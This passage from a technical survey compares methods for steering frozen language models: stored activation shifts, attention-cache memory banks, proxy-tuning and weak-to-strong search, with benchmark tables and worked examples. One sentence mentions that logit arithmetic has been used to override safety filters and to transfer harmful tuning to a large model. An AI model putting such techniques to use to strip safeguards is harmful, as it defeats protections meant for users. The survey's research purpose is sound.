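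Jumle also tested where a model finds such a fact when it is in the prompt, by running the same prompt with the dog named Pepper and with the dog named Rocky, then copying activations from one run into the other at a single position. Copying at the name changed the answer completely until late in the network, while copying at "dog" in the question had no effect. The test covered only seven facts, on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen3.5 2B, but the result fits the explanation that the model reads the answer from the place where the user stated it, and a vector added throughout the reply does not provide such a place.

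### Leanings and a disputed test

For preferences, the judge gave a coherent reply +1 if its recommendations suited the user's preference, −1 if they went against it, and 0 if they did neither. Incoherent replies also received 0. At a strength of 1, stored leanings raised the average score by 0.20 in the 2B model (95% interval 0.04 to 0.38) and 0.11 in the 9B model (0.004 to 0.24). Stating the leaning in the prompt raised it far more, by 0.72 and 0.81 respectively.

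At a strength of 2, the judge rated 61% of the 2B model's replies and 41% of the 9B model's as incoherent, compared with 14% and 3% without memory. At a strength of 3, most replies were incoherent. The useful range was therefore narrow, which may be partly because of the design. What the software adds at layer 20 stays in the residual stream, and the shift it adds at layer 21 already includes the statement's effect on layer 20, so layer 21 receives that effect twice. With additions at three layers, a nominal strength of 1 could push the last layer much further than the original statement did.

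The memory's effect also varied widely between leanings. It worked well for vegans, vegetarians, early risers and people who prefer quiet, but had no effect for people with coeliac disease, lactose intolerance or young children. An average gain is of limited use if the memory fails on the dietary needs that matter most for health. The six specific preferences and circumstances barely changed the replies at any strength.

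Jumle had registered the claim that leanings would produce a gain at strengths of both 1 and 2 and clearly outperform every control, such as a random vector of the same length. The claim failed on both models. At a strength of 2, the intervals for the gain and for the advantage over the random vector both included zero.

However, the result depends on which model judges the replies. The original judge, Qwen3.5 9B, was one of the two models under test. It was also the strictest about coherence, accepting 62% of the preference replies, while other competent judges accepted 72–76%. Jumle later had three models from other families and one larger Qwen model relabel all 34,200 replies from the study. Individually, only the larger Qwen judge supported the claim, and only for the 2B model. But a majority vote of the three judges from other families supported it for both models, with gains of 0.36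 and 0.28 at a strength of 2.

Combining the judges' labels cancels some of their errors, so a vote can pass even when each judge fails on its own. There are still reasons to keep the registered result as the main one. Jumle added the extra judges after seeing the original analysis, and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, had failed a basic check. The fact's word was missing from 48% of the replies that it labelled as using a fact. Jumle also planned a human check of the labels but didn't do it. The evidence for a small benefit at a strength of 1 is fairly good, but it is still unclear whether there is a benefit at 2.

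### How a dislike returns as a like

A stored shift is a difference, so its meaning depends on what the software subtracts. Suppose the effect of "I can't stand jazz music" is the sum of three parts: D for expressing dislike, J for the topic of jazz, and B for the link between the two. The opposite statement, "I'm a huge jazz fan", has the same J but different values D′ and B′. Jumle compared three references:

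| What the shift subtracts | What remains | Change in score, 2B | Change in score, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite statement | (D − D′) + (B − B′) | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Nothing | D + J + B | −0.25 | −0.31 |
| The average of eight similar dislikes (rock, pop and so on) | Mostly J, minus the other topics | −0.38 | −0.37 |

A positive change means replies avoided what the user dislikes. With either of the other two references, the memory pushed replies towards what the user dislikes. After storing "I can't stand jazz music" with the similar dislikes subtracted, the 9B model recommended Miles Davis, Bill Evans and Chet Baker.

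Models represent negation weakly, so B is probably small compared with J. If J remains in the shift, it makes jazz more likely whether or not the user likes it. Subtracting the opposite statement's activations removes J. B − B′ must then make the result specific to jazz, since D − D′ alone would express dislike without a target. When the output matrix was applied to the stored shifts, they also favoured disliked things unless the opposite had been subtracted. For positive statements, shifts computed with any of the three references favoured the liked thing, because the topic and the preference both push towards it.

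The reversal held on both models, as Jumle had predicted, and two of the judges from other families confirmed it. The larger Qwen judge agreed on every direction, but its interval touched zero for the shift with nothing subtracted. The result is based on only seven dislikes for the 2B model and eight for the 9B model, but the original judge found that all of them moved in the wrong direction when the similar dislikes were subtracted.

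Contrastive activation addition avoids this problem because it always subtracts an opposite answer. A memory that records ordinary conversation has no opposite answer to subtract unless one is written for it. Jumle reports that references written by a larger model reproduced the effect in follow-up experiments. Storing the topic and the attitude separately also worked when the attitude was known, but detecting the attitude automatically remains unsolved.

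### The 2B and 9B models side by side

The two models failed in similar ways. At a strength of 2, the 9B model stayed coherent more often, but it was also more coherent to begin with. The share of incoherent replies rose by 47 percentage points in the 2B model and 38 in the 9B model. The 9B model gained less from stored leanings at a strength of 1, but the intervals overlap widely, so this doesn't show that larger models respond less. The 9B model also didn't make better use of stored facts.

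Two model sizes from one family can't establish a trend. Jumle chose the layers on the 2B model and used the same relative depths on the 9B model, so the larger model might have done better with layers chosen for it. The comparison does show that the failure with facts and the reversal of dislikes occur in both models.

### Changes that vary with the question

If averaging causes the loss, a stored change that varies with the question should lose less. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested such a method on text classification. They ran 256 unlabelled questions with and without 30 worked examples in the prompt, then fitted a matrix that takes a question's activation without the examples and predicts how the examples would shift it. The matrix computes a separate shift for each new question from that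 question's activation.

On Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy over eight datasets was 63.5% without examples and 82.7% with them. The best earlier method for compressing examples into a vector reached 70.8%, and the matrix reached 75.5%. The matrix recovered 62% of the gain from the examples, compared with 38% for the earlier method. The earlier methods also intervene at different points in the network, so the fact that the matrix's effect depends on the question may not explain the whole improvement.

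Mazzawi and colleagues built a matrix into the weights, so the model was no longer frozen. Gemma 3 1B could then recall 32 invented pairs of words with 91% accuracy, compared with 100% when the pairs were in the prompt. Accuracy fell considerably when the questions had a different format from those used to compute the matrix. They also added a vector, so the result doesn't isolate the matrix's contribution, but it does show that the same kind of information can be stored outside the prompt if the stored change varies with the input.

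Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that injecting a single vector acts like giving the model one worked example. In their simplified model, one example can only produce answers along one direction, which is not enough for a two-way task, where the model has to turn x into y and also y into x. On such tasks, real language models stayed near 50% accuracy with an injected vector but often succeeded with worked examples in the prompt.

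The evidence from writing style is more mixed. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors for 36 style preferences on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. As the fixed-average argument predicts, formal tone and bullet points were among the easiest to produce, and rhyme, which matters mainly at the ends of lines, was among the hardest. But rhetorical questions and words in capitals also worked well, although they belong only at certain points in a text. Familiarity may matter too, since most of the successful styles are ones that models already use. The styles came through more weakly when the researchers applied several vectors at once, which is another difficulty for a memory that has to hold many preferences.

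Steering can also supplement text instead of replacing it. *FleetPilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps examples of a user's past writing in the prompt and adds a vector for that user's style. To build the vectors, it runs the model on a past question and answer, once with other text from the same user as context and once with text from different users. The difference in activations reflects only the context, because the question and answer stay the same. For each new request, the system retrieves the most relevant differences and averages them, with separate vectors for the attention and feedforward parts of a layer.

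When writing headlines in an author's style, FleetPilot scored 0.182 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the author's real headline. Examples alone scored at most 0.167, and fixed vectors for each user, also combined with examples, scored 0.169 to 0.171. A version of FleetPilot that retrieved its vectors but added them at only one point, after the whole layer, scored 0.174. Retrieval therefore seems to account for only a small part of the improvement over fixed vectors, and adding vectors at two points in the layer for more of it.

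FleetPilot subtracts other people's contexts instead of the opposite preference, which makes its reference similar to the one that reversed dislikes in Jumle's study. This probably matters little for style, because there is often no attitude to reverse and the prompt still contains what the user wrote. A system that relied on such vectors alone to remember dislikes would be more likely to reverse them.

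## Guidance stored in the attention cache

Guidance text in a prompt can affect each question differently because the model compares each new token's query with the text's keys. A stored activation change loses this dependence on the question, but an operator can preserve it by storing the text's keys and values instead. Later text doesn't change them, so the software can compute them once and load them before any question.

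In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) compared putting supporting paragraphs in the prompt with loading them from a saved cache, using 500 HotPotQA questions with Qwen3 8B and 200 with Llama 3.1 8B. Both methods gave the same answer to every question. On Qwen3, accuracy was 28.4% without the paragraphs and 65.2% with them in either form, so a cache can carry the kind of facts that constant shifts could not. The formatting has to match, because accuracy fell by about 6 points on both models when Pustovit saved the paragraphs without the markers that normally surround a system message. Unlike written notes, a saved cache works only with the model that produced it.

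### Changing the entries that are already there

Pustovit also steered the models by shifting cached values, using the average difference between careful and careless code examples. On a 0 to 9 scale for error handling, Qwen3's score rose from 0.60 to 1.93 and Llama's from 1.47 to 2.47. Putting the examples in the prompt gave 3.67 and 3.80, so the shift achieved about 43% of the prompt's gain on each model. Shifting both keys and values quickly made the output incoherent, probably because these models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so adding keys from different positions produces a meaningless mixture.

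In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) shifted the keys and values of only one token, at the end of the prompt, once before the reply began. They did this to try to make six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters reason step by step. The shift outperformed a prompt asking for such reasoning in 13 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, including all six models on ARC-Challenge but only two on GSM8K.

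Other methods add new entries to the cache. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) trains extra keys and values for every layer while the model's weights stay frozen. *Memory Inception* (May 2026) computes the new entries from ordinary text, without training.

### How Memory Inception adds a reminder

In *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the software puts a reminder such as a style description into short templates and runs them through the frozen model. It keeps the activations h of the reminder's own tokens and turns each into a key and a value with the model's own matrices:

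k = W_K × Norm(h), v = W_V × Norm(h)

Each key-value pair is a slot in a memory bank. The software stores the keys without positional rotation, so the reminder isn't tied to any place in the conversation. It attaches the bank to only some of the attention heads (the parts of a layer that attend separately) in a few layers, and leaves the visible conversation unchanged. A calibration step chooses the layers and heads where the model's queries match the intended reminder much better than an opposite one.

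The effect of a cached reminder depends on the question, as an attention head with two slots shows. Suppose one slot holds a conversation token with key (1, 0) and the other holds the reminder with key (0, 1). Without the usual scaling, a question with query (0, 2) has dot products of 0 and 2 with these keys, so the reminder receives 88% of the attention after softmax. For a question with query (2, 0), it receives only 12%. If the reminder's value is 10 units along some direction, it adds 8.8 units to the head's output for the first question and 1.2 for the second. A constant steering vector of length 5 in the same direction would add 5 units both times.

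Each generated token has its own query, so the reminder's contribution can also change from token to token. But because attention weights sum to one, a strong reminder can leave little attention for what the user said. For the first question, the conversation token's share falls from 100% to 12%.

Real banks have hundreds of slots, which could outweigh a short conversation by number alone. Liu and colleagues therefore divide attention between the bank and the conversation according to a score based on the average match:

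score = log[(1/M) × sum over slots m of e^(s(m))] + gain

Here M is the number of slots, s(m) is how well slot m matches the query, and the gain sets the reminder's strength. Raising the gain by 1 multiplies the bank's odds by about 2.7. A second bank can hold the opposite behaviour, with a negative adjustment that lowers that bank's share. The software used for Qwen3 only approximates this rule, because it replaces the conversation's average match with a single stand-in score. Most of the results below come from this approximation.

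### Personality control

Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30.5 billion parameters but uses about 3.3 billion for each token. They compared Memory Inception with a prompt containing the same guidance and with a fixed vector from contrastive activation addition. In the first test, the models rated themselves from 1 to 5 on a 50-item questionnaire covering five personality traits. The net score is the change in the target trait minus the average absolute change in the other four.

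| Method | Target change, Llama | Drift, Llama | Net, Llama | Target change, Qwen3 | Drift, Qwen3 | Net, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.10 | 0.455 | 0.645 | 0.88 | 0.525 | 0.355 |
| Fixed vector | 0.30 | 0.115 | 0.185 | 0.20 | 0.085 | 0.115 |
| Memory Inception | 0.98 | 0.205 | 0.775 | 0.40 | 0.130 | 0.270 |

Prompting moved the target trait most on both models, but it also changed the other traits most. Memory Inception had the best net score on Llama and came second on Qwen3. Its average on Llama obscures a large failure on extraversion, which it raised by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the prompt.

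When the models wrote free text instead, the order reversed. The prompt had the better net score on Llama (−0.52 against −0.60), Memory Inception had the better score on Qwen3 (0.44 against 0.26), and the fixed vector came last on both. The unsteered models scored −0.98 and −0.81, so the prompt and Memory Inception improved on the baseline even where their scores were negative. The Qwen3 result probably rests on very little text, because all its trait averages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six replies per trait.

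### A change of guidance in mid-dialogue

The second test has 204 dialogues of 8, 16 or 24 turns. Partway through, the user asks for a different style, for instance anxious instead of dismissive. The operator can then update the memory bank, while the prompt baseline keeps its original instruction. Liu and colleagues report replacing the prompt only as a side check, because it adds visible text. GPT-4o-mini scores the later replies for both styles, and alignment is the new style's score minus the old one's.

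The headline results on Qwen3 clearly favour Memory Inception, but the detailed results, which cover six style changes at three lengths, do not. The table shows both, with the 18 detailed results weighted equally. Quality is scored out of 10.

| Method on Qwen3 | Alignment, headline | Alignment, detailed | Quality, headline | Quality, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt kept | 0.44 | 0.39 | 8.54 | 8.49 |
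| Fixed vector | 0.53 | 0.81 | 8.44 | 8.35 |
| Memory Inception | 0.82 | 0.75 | 7.75 | 6.81 |
| Prompt replaced | – | 0.84 | – | 8.08 |

Differences in the number of dialogues or turns behind each result seem too small to explain the gap for the fixed vector. In the detailed figures, replacing the prompt gave slightly better alignment than Memory Inception and much better replies. The fixed vector also did at least as well as Memory Inception. In the longest dialogues that changed from dismissive to anxious, the two had similar alignment (2.52 for the fixed vector and 2.48 for Memory Inception), but the fixed vector scored 7.42 for quality and Memory Inception scored 3.98.

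On Llama, the fixed vector also had the highest alignment in the headline results, at 1.55, compared with 1.52 for Memory Inception and 1.18 for the original prompt. Memory Inception again had the lowest quality, at 7.00. The test therefore supports the claim that an operator can change the guidance without changing the conversation, but not the claim that this works better than changing the prompt.

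A related test put a long text in the opposite style before the dialogue to see whether the guidance would hold. Liu and colleagues report that Memory Inception held up best on Qwen3, especially for dismissive and anxious styles. On Llama, prompting usually worked better. After the longest opposing text, the dismissive style scored 8.45 out of 10 with a prompt and 3.92 with Memory Inception, although the quality of the prompted dialogues was still rather low.

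### Advice for mathematics and physics

A memory bank can also hold longer advice. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 derive general advice from a few solved problems in each subject, then removed the problems, equations and answers. The advice for electromagnetism, for example, is to write down the boundary conditions between materials before solving for the field. They gave Qwen3 the advice either in the prompt or as a memory bank, and tested the model on new problems from PHYSICS (university physics) and HARDMath (applied mathematics). Scores include partial credit.

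| Benchmark | No advice | Prompt | Memory Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYSICS | 73.9% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| HARDMath | 60.8% | 67.3% | 63.8% |

On PHYSICS, Memory Inception had the best score in 10 of 12 combinations of subject and reasoning mode. Its average lead over the prompt was only 1.5 points, and Liu and colleagues give no margin of error. On HARDMath, it gained less than half as much as the prompt, although Liu and colleagues claim in their abstract that it outperformed prompting on that benchmark. The largest gap was on one of two sets of Laplace integrals, where the prompt raised the score from 25 to 29 out of 30 and Memory Inception lowered it to 22. Memory Inception did better on differential equations, scoring 14 out of 54 to the prompt's 11. Exact wording may matter more for some kinds of problem, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

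The personality and style banks reduced ordinary ability only slightly. Across six of them, Qwen3's scores fell by an average of 2.0 percentage points on GSM8K and 0.1 on MMLU. Prompts with the same guidance lowered the scores by 2.8 and 1.6 points, while fixed vectors lowered GSM8K by 0.6 points and left MMLU unchanged. The GSM8K figures come from 200 questions, so a loss of 2 points is four questions.

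### Where the storage saving comes from

A visible prompt fills the cache at every layer and a bank only at the chosen ones, so the saving is

saving = (all layers × prompt tokens) / (chosen layers × bank slots)

A bank that uses five of a model's 48 layers and has as many slots as the prompt has tokens takes 9.6 times less space than a cache covering all 48 layers. Liu and colleagues report savings of about 6 times for long dialogues on Llama, 63 to 74 times on HARDMath and 60 to 118 times on PHYSICS. Savings above 9.6 times require fewer slots than prompt tokens, or fewer layers.

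Short guidance can take more space as a bank than as a prompt. In one dialogue example on Qwen3, the two banks together had 912 slots at each of six layers, or 5,472 stored pairs. A prompt stores 48 pairs per token, so one shorter than 114 tokens would take less space. Liu and colleagues based their reported savings on the number of stored entries and did not measure the software's actual memory use or speed.

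### From one dialogue to the next session

None of these experiments tested whether guidance survives into a new session. The questionnaire and reasoning problems involved single answers, and the style tests ended with the dialogue. An operator could save a bank and reload it the next day, but it would then be a setting, as the first section uses the term, rather than persistent state. The same is true of the caches used by Pustovit and by Belitsky and colleagues, because the operator prepares them before the question arrives.

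Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, did test memory across sessions, though for facts and not for guidance. The base model is Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter Google model in which one part reads the input and another writes the answer. Its weights stay frozen, but Jeong trained small adapters, with 1 to 21 million parameters, to read from a memory of 64 vectors. After each turn of a conversation, most versions update the memory P by

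P(t) = 0.95 × P(t−1) + AᵀV

where V comes from the current turn and A determines which memory vectors receive it. These updates continue after training, without changing any weights.

The test used LoCoMo, a set of long conversations divided into as many as 30 sessions, with questions about what the speakers said. The model saw only the current turn, so anything earlier had to come from the memory. Jeong scored answers by F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. The unmodified model scored 6.4. Three of the six adapters raised this to between 9.5 and 13.2, while the other three brought it close to zero. With a memory about ten times larger, all six beat the unmodified model, scoring 8.3 to 12.7. With the small memory, the three successful adapters scored 9.7 to 11.0 after 30 sessions, compared with 5.6 without memory.

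These scores are low and may not reflect remembered facts. One adapter used a decay of 0.95 per turn, which shrinks what a turn adds to the memory to about two millionths after 256 turns. Yet it scored 9.0% on recall both for evidence 64 turns old and for evidence more than 256 turns old. The recall score compares answers with the memory intact and with it emptied, and counts gains but not losses, so random variation alone would produce a positive score. Emptying the memory also lowered F1 to 2–4 points below that of the unmodified model, which makes the intact memory look more useful by comparison. Testing with memory from a different conversation would show how much of the gain depends on the right facts. Jeong calls the work a pilot study, with one model, one dataset and one training run.

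A follow-up, *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (Jeong, 2026), applies the six designs to GPT-2 (124 million parameters), using adapters of about 0.8 to 4.7 million parameters. It reports that the same three designs work with a small memory and all six work with a larger one. However, its summary results match those for Flan-T5-XL to two decimal places, despite a different base model and a changed recall formula. Two separate experiments are very unlikely to match this closely, so the follow-up can't count as independent evidence that the method works on a second model.

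## A small tuned model adjusting a large model's word probabilities

Two models with the same vocabulary score the same list of tokens, so a developer can train only a small model and add the resulting change in its logits to the logits of a frozen large model. A saved attention cache, by contrast, works only with the model that produced it. Unlike a mapped vector, this method doesn't use a direction in the large model's activation space.

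### Adding the effect of tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call their method proxy-tuning. It uses a large untuned model M, a small untuned model S₀, and S, which is the same small model after tuning. All three read the text so far, and the software combines their logits for each candidate token:

combined logit = M + (S − S₀)

After softmax, adding the logit difference multiplies the large model's probability for each token by S's probability divided by S₀'s, and rescales the results to sum to one. The software recomputes the difference for every token, so the adjustment depends on the text. The formula comes from DExperts, a 2021 method for controlling attributes such as toxicity.

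Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. An untuned model has only learned to continue text, so it may carry on with another question, beginning with "What". With invented logits, the calculation could look like this:

| Next token | M | S₀ | S | Combined logit | Probability, M alone | Probability, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 70.5% | 1.6% |
| Canberra | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 25.9% | 86.7% |
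| Sydney | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.5% | 11.7% |

The last column comes from e⁰ = 1, e⁴ = 54.6 and e² = 7.4, each divided by their sum, 63.0. On its own, the small tuned model would answer "Sydney" with a probability of 70.5%. But it already scored Sydney one point higher than Canberra before tuning, so the subtraction cancels that difference. The remaining adjustment makes the large model more likely to answer the question, and its knowledge favours the correct answer.

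### Results on Llama 2

Liu and colleagues used the 7B base and chat versions of Llama 2 to guide the 70B base model. They compared the result with Meta's 70B chat model, which was tuned directly. The last column gives the share of the gain from direct tuning that proxy-tuning recovered.

| Test (percent) | 70B untuned | 7B tuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B directly tuned | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
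| AlpacaFarm, win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers both true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |
| ToxiGen, toxic replies (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning recovered an average of 88% of the gain from direct tuning at 70B and 91% at 13B. Instruction following, toxicity and written TruthfulQA answers raise the average, and on these the 7B chat model already does about as well as the 70B one. On mathematics, where the two chat models differ most, proxy-tuning recovered only about half of the gain.

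The effect on knowledge is less clear. The proxy-tuned 70B model's written answers to TruthfulQA were true 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the weights alone may preserve knowledge better. But the proxy-tuned model scored nine points lower on the multiple-choice version. In the 13B model, the words that gained the most probability came from phrases such as "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide", so a more cautious style may explain part of the improvement.

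A guide tuned for one task did better. After Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model on GSM8K's training problems, it scored 40.6% alone and raised the 70B model's score to 53.9%. A directly trained 70B model scored 67.9%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the guided model scored 62.7% and the directly trained one 63.1%.

For programming, however, the large model added little. The guide, a 7B Code Llama model, solved 68.9% of problems on one benchmark and 53.6% on another. The guided 13B model solved 65.7% and 42.8%, and the guided 70B model 70.7% and 50.6%, so three of the four guided results were worse than using the small model alone. The formula can be rearranged as S + (M − S₀), which adds the benefit of a larger general model (M − S₀) to a small specialist (S). That benefit may be small here because the specialist was further trained on far more code.

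### Scoring partial continuations instead

Proxy-tuning requires the large model's logits, which many commercial providers don't fully expose. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use the same kind of small pair without them. The large model writes several possible continuations, and the small models only decide which to keep. Each partial reply y to a prompt x receives the score

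score(y) = log S(y | x) − log S₀(y | x)

where S(y | x) is the probability that the tuned small model gives to the whole partial reply. If S gives one candidate a probability of 0.02 and S₀ gives it 0.005, its score is log 4, or about 1.4. A candidate to which both give 0.03 scores zero, so the search prefers the first even though S considers the second more likely.

The score has a theoretical basis. If training maximises a reward r while penalising departures from the original model, the ideal tuned model satisfies

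S(y | x) = S₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here β sets the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives a score of r/β − log Z(x). Because Z(x) is the same for every reply to a prompt, ranking complete replies by score ranks them by reward. For a partial reply, the score estimates the reward that a good continuation would earn. These relationships hold only approximately for a real tuned model.

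The search keeps W partial replies. It samples K continuations of L tokens for each, keeps the W best of the W × K results, and repeats until the replies are complete. With W = K = 4 and L = 5, the large model generates 16 five-token continuations at every step.

| Requirement | Proxy-tuning | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the large model | Logits for the whole vocabulary | Sampled text |
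| Vocabulary | Shared, or matched by extra software | Any, because the small models can re-encode the text |
| Extra computation | Two small-model runs per token | Extra samples from the large model, plus scoring by both small models |

With these settings, the large model generates about 16 times as many tokens as the final reply contains. Unlike proxy-tuning, the search is also limited to text that the large model generates. In the GSM8K experiment, proxy-tuning made the large models use an unusual answer format, which only the guide had been tuned to produce, in at least 99.7% of replies.

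Zhou and colleagues first trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to write positive film reviews or good summaries, then used it to guide a search over the outputs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. For summaries, the search clearly outperformed adding logit differences and nearly matched direct tuning. For film reviews, adding the logit difference at a well-chosen strength worked better than the search, perhaps because changing individual words is often enough to change the sentiment.

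The search also used existing pairs of 7B models to guide large models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo and corrects for length. The win rate rose from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama 3 70B and from 16.0% to 20.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which is available only through OpenAI's interface. The small models' own win rates were around 10%. The gains are modest, and it is unclear what share of the possible gain the search recovered, because there were no directly tuned versions of the large models for comparison.

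A wider search is not always better, because it also finds more replies that score well by mistake. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) analyses this problem for other scorers. It gives the useful width of a search as 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), where Δ is the true difference in quality between candidates and σ is the scorer's noise. The useful width is about 2.6 when Δ equals σ and 8.4 when Δ is twice σ. The formula has not been checked on small-pair scores, but the paper's practical advice, to compare widths of one and two on a few examples first, takes little compute to follow.

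### Small reasoning models as guides

Zhou and colleagues left open whether their search helps on tasks with correct answers, such as mathematics. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026) covers mathematics but reverses the roles, using a large model to score chunks written by a small one. The most informative later tests of small models guiding large ones add logit differences, as proxy-tuning does.

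In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adjusted a large model's word probabilities using small models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions. They expected this training to have a similar effect across model sizes because it changes few tokens. The untuned Qwen2.5 32B's top prediction matched the next token 95% of the time in solutions written by its trained counterpart. Most mismatches occurred where the trained model checked its work or changed approach.

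On six mathematics benchmarks, a 14B pair recovered an average of 84.8% of the gain from training the 32B model directly, and a 7B pair recovered 63.4%. Average accuracy over the six gives a more sober picture:

| Guide | Trained guide alone | Guided 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| 14B | 53.5% | 56.2% |

The untuned 32B model scored 45.3% and the directly trained one 58.8%. A developer who already has the trained 14B model gains less than three points by adding the 32B model and the untuned 14B model, while the total rises from 14 to 60 billion parameters. High recovery can mean that the small tuned model was already nearly as good as the directly trained large model.

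Using a smaller guide better tests whether the two sizes complement each other. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) guided Qwen2.5 32B with a 1.5B model trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The last column shows a 32B model trained directly on such solutions.

| Benchmark (percent correct) | 1.5B guide | 32B alone | Guided 32B | 32B directly tuned |
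|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |
| Average of six benchmarks | 33.1 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 60.2 |

The science and programming results are the best evidence that a weak guide can improve a stronger model, because the guide was much worse than the 32B model at both. The guide apparently contributed a way of working through problems, since the guided model backtracked and checked its results far more often. On AIME 2025, however, the guided model barely beat the guide. Overall, the method recovered 30% of the gain from direct tuning on 800,000 examples, and 45% of the smaller gain that another 32B model got from 1,000 examples.

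AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 22.5% with the 1.5B guide to 35.8% with a 7B guide. Zhang and colleagues don't give the 7B model's own score in this comparison, so the improvement may mostly reflect a stronger guide. Running the 1.5B pair and the large model in sequence slowed generation by about 25%, from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second.

Ouyang and colleagues used an 8B pair to raise Llama 3.1 70B's score from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K, but only from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH500. They note that the small model's training had included problems from the same sources. Zhang and colleagues applied their Qwen guide to Llama 3.3 70B and two 32B models from other families by matching tokens with similar spellings. Accuracy on MATH500 rose for all three. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the need for a shared vocabulary by combining predictions byte by byte. This allowed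 a 1B OLMo 2 pair to improve Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination also beat the tuned 1B model.

### Which errors carry over

Proxy-tuning would match direct tuning exactly if tuning changed the large model's logits by the same amounts as the small model's. The small model's accuracy therefore matters less than how similarly tuning changes the two models. Ouyang and colleagues found that proxy-tuning recovered more of the gain from direct tuning when tuning shifted the logits of the two model sizes in similar directions. The 7B pair also recovered more of that gain on a 14B model (83.9%) than on the 32B model (63.4%), which fits their suggestion that a large gap in ability hinders transfer.

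The method should therefore work best when tuning teaches a habit that the large model can carry out with its own knowledge, such as answering in a certain format or checking a calculation. Errors that the small model made equally before and after tuning cancel, but errors it learned during tuning carry over to the combined logits. In the Australian example, suppose tuning had raised the small model's logit for "Sydney" from 1 to 6 instead of 3. The combined logits would be 0, 4 and 5, and the large model would answer "Sydney" with a probability of 73%, even though it has the knowledge to answer correctly.

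Tuning can also teach a small model habits that make sense only because of its own limits. If it learns to decline obscure questions because it can't answer them, the difference S − S₀ will push the large model to decline them too. This may explain what happened on TruthfulQA when the difference was multiplied by a strength α, which is 1 in ordinary proxy-tuning. As α increased, answers became steadily more truthful, but their informativeness peaked at α = 0.4. In *ProxyThinker* (2025), which guides models that take images as well as text, values of α from 0.1 to 1 improved the large model, but its performance approached the small guide's as α neared 1.5.

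The same formula transfers harmful tuning to the large model, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work had used logit arithmetic to override safety filters. A developer can also train the small model with the large model's logits already in the calculation, so that it learns what the large model lacks. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) warns that errors can then pass from the large model to the small one, because the small model learns the noise in the large model's logits when they are weighted too heavily.

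Bad guidance can do more damage in a long solution because it affects more tokens. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two players take turns removing one or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last one wins. The guided model correctly worked out that a player facing 21 counters can win, then listed 21 among the losing positions. This hid the repeating pattern that solves the problem, and the model went back to working through the positions one at a time. In another case, it repeated the same derivation for over 1,000 tokens and then guessed. Zhang and colleagues suggest lowering the guidance strength when the text starts repeating, which would add feedback to a method whose strength is currently fixed.

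## Carrying a steering direction from a small model to a larger one

A mapped vector uses the small model only during preparation, whereas logit guidance runs the small models for every token the large model generates. Researchers find a direction in the small model, convert it once, and add the result to the large model's activations like any other steering vector. This requires a rule for converting one model's activations into another's.

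### Fitting a map between two models

The usual rule is an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

h_L ≈ A h_S + p

Here h_S and h_L are the small and large models' activations for the same token, A is the matrix and p is the offset. To fit the map, researchers run both models on the same text, record both activations at each position, and choose the A and p that give the smallest average error. The models need to split text into tokens the same way so that the positions match. Many researchers use ridge regression, which also penalises large entries in A to reduce the risk of fitting noise.

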